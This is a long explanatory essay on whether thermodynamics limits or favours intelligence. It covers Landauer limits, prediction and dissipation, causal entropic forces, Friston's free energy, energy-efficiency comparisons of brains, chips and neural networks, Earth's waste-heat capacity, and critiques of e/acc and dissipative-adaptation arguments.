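Earlier the same year, Yudkowsky had applied the second law to beliefs in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. If a belief is accurate, something in the believer's brain must be correlated with the thing it is about. The usual measure of this correlation is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Two things can't become correlated unless they interact, directly or through something else, and Yudkowsky held that correlating them takes thermodynamic work. On this view, claiming to know something without evidence is like claiming to have invented a perpetual motion machine, because a mind that could learn where a molecule was without looking could use that knowledge to run Szilard's engine and turn heat into work forever.

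The requirement to observe seems right, but how much entropy observing must create is more debatable. Bennett's demon uses up only blank memory, one bit for each random bit it learns, and Norton denies any general rule that learning must increase entropy.

Whoever is right, the energy involved is small. A mind that took in ten million bits a second for eighty years would collect about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ bits. Erasing all of them at the Landauer limit would take 7 × 10⁻⁵ joules, enough to lift a five-gram grape a millimetre and a half.

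The argument also covers only facts that come from outside. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, a reversible computer could work out the consequences of what it already knows while dissipating almost no energy. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best moves in every position, so a beginner who has read them has, in Shannon's sense, all the information a grandmaster needs. Much of what people call intelligence lies in working out the best move from the rules, which the second law barely constrains.

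### Memory that predicts nothing

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) gives a more exact relation between knowledge and energy. It considers a small system, such as a protein, in contact with a heat bath at temperature T and driven by a fluctuating signal, such as the concentration of some chemical. Each time the signal changes, it does work on the system, which then settles into a new state and exchanges heat with the bath.

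At any moment the system's state s_t is correlated with the present signal x_t. The mutual information between them is the system's memory, I_mem. The state may also be correlated with the next value of the signal, x_{t+1}, and this mutual information is its predictive power, I_pred. Still and colleagues proved that the average work dissipated as the signal changes is

W_diss = kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred)

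with information in bits. They call the difference in brackets "nostalgia". The reason for the equation is that a correlation between a system and its surroundings is a store of free energy worth kT ln 2 per bit, which is what Szilard's operator exploits. When the signal moves on, the part of the correlation that no longer holds is lost, along with the work someone could have got from it.

If a signal is 0 or 1 and has a 90% chance of keeping its value at each step, a system that tracks it perfectly knows one bit about the present but only 0.53 bits about the next value. The other 0.47 bits are nostalgia, which wastes about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of free energy per step at room temperature. The system would waste the whole bit's worth if the signal were a series of coin tosses, and nothing if the signal never changed. It also dissipates energy while it settles, so nostalgia gives only a minimum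 for the total. *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018) found that in simple models nostalgia accounts for all the dissipation when the signal changes very slowly. For faster signals, it still gives a lower limit on nostalgia's share.

The theorem also tightens the Landauer limit. A device that erases information while a signal drives it must give off at least the usual kT ln 2 per bit plus the energy wasted through its nostalgia, so it can approach the limit only by predicting the signal as well as possible.

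This matters most for molecules. Many molecular machines run on ATP, a fuel that supplies about 20 kT per molecule, and some come close to 100 per cent efficiency, so wasting even one kT is significant. For a person, the waste is negligible. By the same formula, memorising a megabyte of useless news would waste about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds.

The theorem assumes that a system's free energy falls as it settles, as *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) spells out. It also makes the more restrictive assumption that the system has no effect on the signal, which excludes any agent that acts on what it observes. Low nostalgia is no sign of intelligence, because a stone that registers nothing about the signal has no memory of it, and therefore has no nostalgia and wastes no work. The theorem does show that if two systems remember the same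 amount about the signal, the better predictor wastes less work each time the signal changes.

### A force towards open futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more ways to be crumpled than to be straight. Physicists call this an entropic force, and it equals the temperature times the rate at which entropy changes with position. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, suggested that intelligent behaviour might come from a similar force, with the diversity of a system's possible futures in place of its present entropy. Their force is

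F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

where X is the present state and S_c is the entropy of all the paths the system might follow from X over the next τ seconds:

S_c = −k Σ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

Strictly, the sum is an integral over continuous paths. The "causal path temperature" T_c sets the strength of the force and need not be the temperature of anything. The force pushes a system towards states with more varied futures. It vanishes if τ is zero, if the dynamics are the same everywhere, or if nothing is random.

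Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In the first, a particle in a box moved to the centre. In the second, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. Their explanation is that an upright pole can easily swing to any other angle. In the third, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed another disc stuck inside. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled down both ends of a string at the same moment and brought in an object that neither could reach alone. A loose object within reach increases the number of possible futures, so the force moved the discs in ways that brought one within reach. Interesting behaviour appeared only if the force was strong compared with the system's other forces and the time horizon τ was long enough, which for the pole meant longer than the pole takes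 to swing through half a circle. Wissner-Gross and Freer compared the last two simulations to tests of tool use and cooperation in animals, and proposed a "potentially universal" thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the equations give no force in the simpler cases. If time advances in small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies added at each step. In these simulations the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, so each step adds the same amount wherever the system is. The total is then the same from a corner of the box as from the centre, so nothing pushes the particle inwards. Kappen argued that perfectly elastic walls don't change this, because a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that carried on. In continuous time the path entropy becomes infinite. One can replace it with the entropy relative to some reference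 motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer never specify that motion. Kappen allowed that hidden variables might justify the tool and cooperation results, but not those for the box or the pole. Canessa (2013), in another comment on the paper, called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

Another problem is that no known physical process makes an ordinary particle respond to the variety of its possible futures, whereas heat produces the pull of a rubber band. In the simulations, a computer calculates those futures and applies the force. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could do the same by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world. Most of the intelligence would then be in the model, and the force law doesn't explain how an agent learns one.

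Wissner-Gross told Live Science, in *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, that software based on the idea "self-determines what its own objective is". But the software starts with the objective of keeping options open, and its programmers choose how far ahead it looks and which objects it can push. Many goals require closing options off, such as getting the pole to hang still or finishing a game of chess.

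### Friston's free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued since the mid-2000s that brains, and perhaps all living things, behave as if they were minimising a quantity he calls free energy. It is a statistical quantity and differs from the free energy of the earlier sections. Let o be what an organism senses, s a possible cause of it, p(o, s) the probability that the organism's model of the world gives to the two together, and q(s) its current belief about the cause. Then

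F = Σ q(s) log₂ [q(s) / p(o, s)]

F is never smaller than −log₂ p(o), the improbability in bits of what the organism senses, which statisticians call surprise. F equals the surprise when the organism's belief is the one Bayes' rule gives. An organism can therefore reduce F by correcting its beliefs, which is perception, or by acting so that it senses what its model predicts.

Suppose an animal hears pattering. In its model, the probability of rain was 0.5 before the sound, and the probability of pattering is 0.8 if it is raining and 0.1 if it isn't. While the animal's belief in rain stays at 50 per cent, F is 1.82 bits. When the animal raises that belief to 89 per cent, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to its minimum of 1.15 bits.

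Friston's F is called free energy because its formula has the same form as thermodynamic free energy, U − TS, with −log p(o, s) in place of energy and the temperature set to one. But F isn't measured in joules. In the calculation about rain, F falls by 0.67 bits whether an animal, a data centre or a student with a pencil does it, and however much energy they use. A fall in F supplies no work, and a real brain has to use up thermodynamic free energy to bring it about.

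Critics have asked why a creature that wants to avoid surprise would not shut itself in a dark, silent room. Friston answers that humans expect food, light and company, so they would soon find the room very surprising. This answer works by putting the creature's goals into its model as expectations. The principle can then describe any agent, clever or stupid, with almost any goal, so it does not rank agents by intelligence.

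### Superintelligence and perpetual motion

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, wants to use entropy to show that some claims about AI cannot be true. In a 2025 blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, he compared today's investment in superintelligence to an imagined 1925 in which all the carmakers invested in a car that needs no fuel. He specified in a footnote that he meant a "superintelligence singularity", in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace.

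The mathematics is in Lawrence (2025), *The Inaccessible Game*. The "game" is a set of random variables cut off from all observers. By assumption, the sum of their separate entropies never changes, while their joint entropy grows as fast as that rule allows. The variables therefore move from correlation to independence. For example, two coins that always match have one bit of entropy each but only one bit jointly, because either reveals the other. If they become independent, each still has one bit, but their joint entropy rises to two.

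Lawrence uses it to derive a version of the Landauer limit. Resetting a random bit lowers its entropy by one bit, so the other variables must gain one. A reversible shuffle would only move the information elsewhere. Lawrence treats true erasure as breaking correlations, which raises the joint entropy. In a very large system with only limited correlations, the sum of the separate entropies behaves like energy, and the erasure then dissipates at least kT ln 2. He lists several gaps in the derivation. For example, he has not yet justified restricting it to one family of probability distributions. Even if he closes every gap, he will have a new derivation of a known result. The main text doesn't mention superintelligence.

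Lawrence (2026) argues in *Information, Energy and Intelligence* that superintelligence would violate limits on the speed of learning, the size of memory, the energy needed for computation and the efficiency of any real process. But these limits rule out infinitely fast learning, unlimited memory and computation that uses no energy. Superintelligence usually means a machine much better than people at nearly all mental tasks, which requires none of these. The limit on learning, for example, is the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets how accurate an estimate can be for a given amount of data. Nobody can reliably estimate the bias of a nearly fair coin to better than about half a percentage point from 10,000 tosses. The bound applies equally to people and machines, but a machine can observe more tosses and so make a more accurate estimate.

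Lawrence's own numbers count against his conclusion. He assumes that a brain performs at least 10¹⁵ operations a second, and calculates that a year of this would need at least about 100 joules at the Landauer limit. A human brain uses 6 × 10⁸ joules a year. If each operation erases one bit, a machine could in principle do as much computing as a brain with less than a millionth of the energy.

Lawrence is more cautious elsewhere. In the original post he admitted that the work was far from its goal. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) he asked whether his ideas might lead to a theorem that no intelligence could predict everything, and answered "I don't know". By October, in *Information and Intelligence* (Lawrence, 2026), he was presenting the comparison with perpetual motion as a question, and his conclusion set no limit on intelligence.

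Perpetual motion is impossible in any machine because every part conserves energy, so no arrangement of the parts can create any. Nobody has found a quantity that constrains intelligence in the same way. Physics does rule out self-improvement that continues forever on finite resources, but a limit would have to lie close to the human level to rule out superintelligence, and Lawrence gives no reason to think that any of his limits do.

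### What one bit is worth

Suppose someone did prove a tight thermodynamic bound on how much an agent can learn or compute. It would still not limit what the agent could achieve, because a bit can serve as fuel or as a guide. As fuel, its value is tiny. An agent that has I bits of information about a system at temperature T can extract work of at most

W ≤ −ΔF + kT ln 2 × I

where −ΔF is the drop in the system's thermodynamic free energy. At room temperature each bit adds at most 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lawrence notes in a footnote to his post on Laplace that, for engines of ordinary size, any gain from this would mean burning an internet's worth of data every second.

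A bit used to guide an action can be worth almost any amount of energy. For example, a reservoir that holds a million tonnes of water 100 metres above its turbines has about 10¹² joules of free energy. An operator knows the code that opens the gates except for the last digit, which is equally likely to be 3 or 8, and one wrong attempt will lock the gates permanently. Learning the digit takes one bit and raises the chance of success from a half to certainty, so the bit is worth 5 × 10¹¹ joules on average, more than 10³² times its value as fuel. This breaks no law of thermodynamics, because the work comes from the water and is included in the formula under −ΔF.

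The bits an agent learns and the bits of optimization it achieves can differ just as widely. If the same code also put a thousand valves into their correct positions, one bit of knowledge would yield a thousand bits of optimization. The pseudonymous writer dr s (2023) gives a simple proof in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* that this ratio has no upper limit. Conversely, a perfect record of a million past coin tosses contains a million bits but doesn't help the agent optimize anything.

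### Three kinds of efficiency

People who call an AI "efficient" may mean that it uses little energy per bit erased, per useful answer, or per unit of progress toward its goal. The Landauer limit is the natural benchmark only for energy per bit erased.

Even there, the measure can be misleading. A reversible computer that dissipates a thousand times the limit for each bit it erases can still use far less energy than an ordinary computer working exactly at the limit, if the reversible computer erases only one bit per million logical operations and the other operations dissipate almost no energy.

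Energy per useful answer depends heavily on the method. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a billion, a computer that reads from the top needs 500 million comparisons on average. One that starts in the middle and keeps halving the list needs about 30. If each comparison erases one bit, a machine that uses the halving method and dissipates a million times the Landauer limit needs about 17 times less energy than a machine that reads from the top and operates at that limit. The minimum number of comparisons is a mathematical result that does not depend on thermodynamics.

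Energy per unit of goal achieved includes the energy an agent uses to act as well as to think. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, or 5 × 10¹⁰ joules. If an AI uses a million joules to work out how to cut this by one per cent, it saves 500 times that amount on the first tonne. Making the AI's hardware ten times more efficient would hardly change the total. The chemistry of the process requires at least about six megawatt-hours per tonne, so even a perfectly intelligent agent running this kind of smelter could save little more than half of the electricity.

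## How close are brains and AI chips to the physical limits?

Each time a logic gate in a current chip switches, it releases about 200,000 times as much heat as the Landauer limit. The molecular machines that build proteins in living cells come within a factor of about 30 of the limit. For the human brain, published comparisons range from 1.26 times the limit to 100 million times. Nobody disputes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, so most of the disagreement is about how many operations it performs and what counts as one.

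### Gates and supercomputers

Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, puts machines and cells on a single scale. The unit is an event that sets a two-valued physical variable, such as a voltage or a spin, to a chosen value regardless of its previous value. This erases a bit if the previous value was random. If a machine's internal switching is undocumented, Gurses counts the bits in its output instead, although each of those bits may take many switches to produce.

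| Machine | One operation | Joules per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gate (2023) | one switch of the gate | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 230,000 |
| AI server with eight Nvidia H200 chips | one bit of a 16-bit result | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 28 million |
| El Capitan supercomputer | one bit of a 64-bit result | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 90 million |
| Ribosome | one bit of the choice of amino acid | 9.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 32 |
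| Polymerase | one bit of the choice of nucleotide | 10⁻¹⁹ | 35 |

The table leaves out losses in power stations and cables. Gurses includes them by counting 2.3 joules of primary energy for each joule of electricity, which puts the gate 5.7 orders of magnitude above the limit instead of 5.4. The choice of gate matters more, because published figures range from 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for a bare transistor to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for a practical circuit with its wiring. The table's gate comes from an industry roadmap and drives three other gates.

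El Capitan, which led the TOP500 list of supercomputers through 2025, drew 29.7 megawatts in a benchmark while performing 1.81 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second on 64-bit numbers. Each bit of a result took as much energy as 400 gate switches, partly because the machine also has to power its memory and move data. Adding two 32-bit numbers may take 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules), while fetching them from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much, according to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

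In 1950, switching a vacuum tube once took 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ joules. The energy per switch has since fallen by a factor of about 500 billion, or 11.7 orders of magnitude. Gurses credits miniaturization with at most 4.4 to 5.4 of those orders, and the rest came with the step from tubes to early transistors. Computations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009, but progress has slowed, and the doubling time since 2000 has been nearer 2.6 years. The industry roadmap projects 0.40 femtojoules per switch from 2028 and 0.33 from 2033. The energy would then only halve in the ten years to 2033, and would still be more than 100,000 times the physical limit.

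The need for reliability explains little of this gap. Gurses estimates that an energy barrier of 71 kT would let a switch flip ten trillion times a second for the age of the universe without a thermal error. Even if the switch lost all 71 kT as heat at every flip, it would use about 2,200 times less energy than the gate in the table.

### What cells achieve

A ribosome reads a strand of RNA and adds amino acids to a growing protein in the order the strand specifies. Choosing one of 20 amino acids specifies log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, and the ribosome uses the equivalent of four ATP molecules for each choice. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes et al., 2017) found that this is about 26 times the least free energy that any process could use to do the same job.

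That minimum is useful for comparison, but a slow enough ribosome could in principle dissipate less, because copying from a template is logically reversible, as Bennett pointed out for RNA copying. The figure also leaves out the energy needed to make the amino acids, which raises the energy per bit about sevenfold by Gurses's estimate. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (Tkachenko, 2025) starts from glucose. A glucose molecule holds about 1,800 bits of negentropy, which is enough for six amino acids. Together they carry about 15 bits of sequence, so the efficiency is close to one per cent.

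*Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) gives a much larger number, estimating that all life on Earth performs 10³³ to 10³⁵ "bio-ops" a second. A bio-op is an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. Lloyd and Reilly divided the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight that living things capture by the energy of a bond, so their total is an estimate of energy in different units. It counts a bond broken in digestion the same as one made in copying a gene. The method also can't show whether life computes efficiently, because it assumes that captured energy goes into bio-ops.

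Lloyd and Reilly also conclude that one human body performs about as many operations as all the world's computers, 10²⁰ to 10²² a second. They count single bonds in the body, but only 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ operations a second for each computer processor, even though a processor contains billions of transistors. Data centres drew an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, according to Gurses. If one per cent of that power went into switching gates, the gates switched about 8 × 10²³ times a second, roughly 80 times the top of Lloyd and Reilly's range.

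### Twenty watts

A brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5 per cent more energy than a resting one, according to a review of brain-scan studies described in Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). Much of the brain's 20 watts goes on upkeep and sending signals. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that the cortex uses only 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Even counting only the energy used for computation, it finds that neurons get 10⁸ times fewer bits per joule than an ideal device would. Kempes and colleagues cite estimates that synapses, the junctions between neurons, operate at 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the Landauer limit.

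Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, reach the opposite conclusion, that the brain's energy use is only 1.26 times the limit. They simulated small clusters of neurons arranged on spheres and extrapolated to a whole brain, which gave a maximum of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second on 64-bit numbers. An earlier version of the work, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), gives the formula for converting this rate into a minimum power. The formula assumes that each calculation erases 128 bits, so the minimum is 2.37 watts at body temperature. The brain actually uses about 3 watts for computing and communication.

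The 3 watts is an estimate of what real brains use, but the 2.37 watts is calculated from the most that a model brain could do, and Ma and Guo call it "merely a rough reference". If the brain instead did the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Lawrence assumed, each erasing one bit, 3 watts would be about a million times the minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist warned against using the Landauer limit to estimate the brain's computing power, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its output.

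### Is the brain near a practical limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a machine of its size. He was interested in this because it affects how much AI hardware could improve after matching the brain. If brains used a million times more energy than the limit, computers that had just matched them could still become a million times more efficient. There is far less room for a sudden leap from better hardware if brains are already close to the limit.

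Cannell estimates that a bit needs up to about one electronvolt to survive thermal noise, which is around 50 times the Landauer limit. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses that much energy to pass the bit to the next. At about ten bits a second, the brain's wiring would need roughly 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if it tolerated more errors. For synapses, he likens each synaptic event to a multiplication with about 8-bit precision, which takes some 100,000 charged particles if the device represents numbers by quantities of charge. That adds another 0.1 to 1 watt, so the total is not far below the roughly 10 watts he attributes to the brain.

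In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed every step of Cannell's analysis. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 in Cannell's analysis. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard disk drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

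Cannell replied that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. But his figure for wires is wrong for those computers too. A commenter called spxtr gave the example of a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a one-watt signal, which *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces. The cable turns 0.9 watts into heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. At that rate it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's lower bound was about 10. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes traced the error to the tiles. When the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises smoothly, the whole wire rises with it, so no tile holds an old value that the next one must overwrite.

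Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who ran the contest to check Cannell's argument, had once given a talk on Cannell's view and ended up "much more skeptical". The argument survives only as an observation about engineering. Wires on real chips do lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and beating the brain with ordinary parts may be hard, though physics doesn't forbid it.

Another commenter on the contest doubted whether the comparison makes sense, because a computer's calculations per second are results it delivers, whereas synaptic events are internal steps. If we count only delivered results, the brain does terribly at multiplying long numbers. Comparing energy per finished task avoids this problem, and by that measure the brain still does well at learning. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) say in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn over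 a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. At 20 watts, a brain uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years, which the AI server in the table would use in two weeks at full power.

### The least a neural network could use

An artificial neural network works in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and adds the products, which is a linear step. It then applies a nonlinear rule to each sum. Tkachenko analyses the rule called ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. He argues that the linear steps have no minimum energy, because light or sound passing through a suitable material could carry them out reversibly. The nonlinear step leaves each neuron in one of two states, active or inactive, and the next run of the network overwrites that bit. His bound for one run is

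E_min = 2 kT ln 2 × f × N

where N is the number of neurons and f is the fraction of them that go from active to inactive between one run and the next. The 2 is there because about as many neurons switch the other way. In terms of negentropy the bound is simply 2fN bits, at any temperature. Refrigerating the network doesn't help. A colder machine releases less heat, but pumping that heat out to warmer surroundings takes at least as much work as the cooling saved.

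A language model with 70 billion weights and 2.3 million ReLU neurons would have roughly the proportions of some large open models. If each neuron is active half the time at random, f is a quarter, and producing one token (a word or part of one) uses up at least 1.15 million bits of negentropy, or 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules at 300 kelvin.

Real hardware does about two calculations per weight, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ per token. At the AI server's rated power and speed, each calculation takes 1.3 × 10⁻¹² joules, so a token takes 0.18 joules. A token would take 2.3 joules at the energy per calculation El Capitan achieved in its benchmark, which used longer, 64-bit numbers. The server's 0.18 joules is 5 × 10¹³ times Tkachenko's bound. If an ideal irreversible machine would erase 16 bits per calculation, inefficient hardware accounts for a factor of nearly 30 million. The other factor of two million comes from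 doing the linear steps irreversibly.

The 0.18-joule estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes the chips never wait for data. A server handling a single user would have to fetch all 70 billion weights for every token. Based on the energy use of memory quoted earlier, this would take about 23 joules per token, which is one reason companies process many users' requests together.

Tkachenko calls his bound fundamental, but a reversible machine that kept the network's input could go below it by uncomputing the neurons' states instead of erasing them. For a machine that overwrites its neurons, the bound may be too low. ReLU discards both the sign and the size of every negative number, and the formula leaves out the energy needed to erase the size, which the machine must spend unless it stores the size somewhere else.

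### Chips that dissipate less

The lowest energies measured for logic come from superconducting circuits that raise and lower their energy barriers gently enough to recover most of the energy. Gurses cites measurements of 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per switching element and about 10⁻²⁰ joules per gate, at 4.2 kelvin. The first is half the Landauer limit at room temperature, but 35 times the limit at 4.2 kelvin. Keeping the circuits cold takes far more energy than running them. Removing one watt of heat takes at least 70 watts of power, about 230 in a large helium plant and up to 10,000 in a small cooler. With cooling included, the figures rise to between 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻¹⁶ joules. With a large plant, they would be around 300 to 2,000 times less than an ordinary gate uses, but still more than 100 times the room-temperature limit.

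Quantum computers show that reversible logic can save little energy if the equipment around it uses a lot of power. Their gates are reversible, but they must constantly measure and reset some of their quantum bits to remove errors. Google's Willow processor uses about 6 × 10⁻⁴ joules per reset, based on Gurses's estimate of the power its equipment draws. A projected machine with 20 million quantum bits would use about 10⁻⁵ joules per reset, which is still roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ times the Landauer limit.

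Thermodynamic computers use thermal noise as part of the calculation, for instance to draw random samples. In *Nature Communications* in 2025, Patrick Coles and colleagues reported one made of eight coupled electrical circuits on a board, which drew samples and inverted small matrices. Stephen Whitelam's *Generative thermodynamic computing*, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, describes one that turns noise into images, but Whitelam only simulated it on an ordinary computer. Neither result shows that a thermodynamic chip large enough for practical AI would save energy.

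### How much heat can the Earth shed?

All the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, which the Earth can get rid of only by radiating it to space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that this will become the main limit on AI in the coming decades. It claims that the planet is already close to the most heat it can radiate, and that too much waste heat could cause sudden environmental collapse. The paper gives no figure for this maximum, and no fixed maximum exists, because a warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The limit therefore depends on how much warming people will accept.

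Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and warms the surface by about 3 degrees. At that ratio, warming the Earth by one degree would take about 7 × 10¹⁴ watts of extra heat. This is some 35 times all the energy people now use and 12,000 times what data centres use, so waste heat is still a distant limit. If data centres doubled their power every four years, they would produce that much heat in a little over half a century. Gurses calculates that a radiator with the Earth's surface area, absorbing the Earth's sunlight and shedding another 10¹⁹ watts, would run at 769 kelvin, hot enough to melt zinc.

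If computers produced just enough heat to cause one degree of warming, today's gates could switch about 10³⁰ times a second in total, while computers at the Landauer limit could erase 2.4 × 10³⁵ bits a second. Reversible computers could perform more logical operations than that for the same heat.

The source of the power also matters. Zhu and Zhu point out that fossil and nuclear power add new heat, whereas solar and wind power redirect energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. This is nearly right, but dark solar panels on pale desert absorb sunlight that the sand would have reflected. Computers in orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, but they too would have to radiate it, because a vacuum can't carry heat away by contact. A one-gigawatt data centre at 300 kelvin would need a flat radiator of just over a square kilometre, with both faces turned to dark sky.

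## Do the laws of thermodynamics favour the growth of intelligence?

The laws of physics allow far more computation per joule than brains and chips achieve. Some people make the stronger claim that these laws push matter towards intelligence, so the universe is already heading towards smarter civilizations. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that formed on Twitter in 2022 and wants AI to progress as fast as possible, starts from this claim. Its supporters cite results about heat and irreversibility, most of which hold up. But those results don't show that physics favours intelligence over other ways of dissipating energy, and they support a tendency towards dissipation itself only under narrow conditions.

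### The argument for acceleration

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In numbered steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Futures in which it has done so are exponentially more likely than others.
2. Things that copy themselves do this especially well, since more copies use up free energy faster. Evolution is therefore a special case of the same principle.
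3. Intelligence is a faster form of this adaptation, because it finds patterns that lead to new resources. Companies, states and markets do the same on a larger scale.
4. So thermodynamics favours futures with greater and smarter civilizations.
5. We should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

Verdon expects intelligence to move from biology into machines and to spread beyond the solar system, where most of the free energy is. He also opposes heavy regulation of AI because he thinks free markets adapt better than central planners. This is an economic argument that doesn't depend on the thermodynamics.

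Verdon credits the British philosopher Nick Land, the main source of earlier accelerationist thought, with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024) quotes Land's view of where this leads, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and says it hardly matters to him whether that is good or bad. Verdon does care what survives, and wants to spread the "light of consciousness" to the stars. He says that unconscious AIs would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage to conscious ones, but doesn't explain why.

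The physical part of the argument resembles a proposed law of maximum entropy production. In Rod Swenson's version, a system takes whichever path raises entropy fastest, given its constraints. His example is a heated house in winter, which loses heat slowly through the walls until a window opens, and then loses most of it through the window.

Merlo and Barandiaran (2024) argue in *Beyond fatalism* that the difference in temperature between the house and the air outside does not explain what opened the window. The law takes constraints such as the window as given, although in biology constraints are most of what needs explaining. Builders also design houses to keep heat in, and organisms store energy as well as burning it. Any general rule that nature maximizes entropy production also has a clear exception. Ilya Prigogine showed that in many systems close to equilibrium, a steady state produces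 entropy at the lowest rate that the conditions allow. Merlo and Barandiaran conclude that principles of this kind help researchers find out what constrains a system but do not predict how it will develop.

### A film run backwards

For the first step of his argument, Verdon relies on Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called the effect dissipative adaptation. England's work starts from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine a film that shows every molecule of a system in contact with a heat bath at temperature T, and then the same film run backwards. Crooks proved that

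P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

Here P(forward) is the probability that a system starting from the first frame follows the path in the film. P(backward) is the probability that a system starting from the last frame, with all its velocities reversed, retraces that path. Q is the heat released into the bath along the forward path. The relation holds even when an outside force does work on the system, as long as the force varies in reverse order on the backward path.

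A molecular step that releases 3 kT of heat is therefore about 20 times as likely as its reverse. Norton used the same odds to estimate the energy needed for each step of a computation. When friction turns one joule of a billiard ball's motion into heat, the process is about e^(2 × 10²⁰) times as likely as its reverse, so nobody will ever see that heat turn back into the ball's motion.

Crooks's formula compares a path only with its own reverse. A path that absorbs work is likelier than its reverse, but it need not be likelier than another path that starts from the same point. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), a review that calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial", raises this objection. For example, a fallen log can burn in an hour or rot over decades. Both processes release a lot of heat and are practically impossible to undo, but the formula can't be used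 to predict which will happen, because that depends on whether there is a spark.

### The minimum price of a copy

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied this kind of reasoning to things that copy themselves. Suppose a replicator makes copies at a rate g, and a new copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from at a rate δ. Over a short time τ, the probability of going from one replicator to two is gτ, and the probability of going back is δτ. Averaging over all the microscopic ways of making the copy gives a lower limit on the entropy produced:

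ΔS ≥ k ln (g/δ)

A replicator that copies itself quickly and rarely falls apart must therefore dissipate more. England used this relationship to compare RNA with DNA. For an RNA molecule that doubles every hour and has a half-life of four years, he calculated a minimum of about 29 kilojoules of heat per mole, while the chemical reaction that makes the copy releases about 42. DNA lasts around 30 million years. If it copied itself by the same reaction at the same speed, it would have to give off about 67 kilojoules per mole, which is more than the reaction supplies.

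For the bacterium *E. coli*, England needed the probability that a new cell would turn back into food. He estimated it from the chance that all 1.6 billion bonds linking the amino acids in its proteins would break within one 20-minute generation. By the preprint's figures, the bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat. England revised the estimate in the version published in 2013, where the ratio is closer to five.

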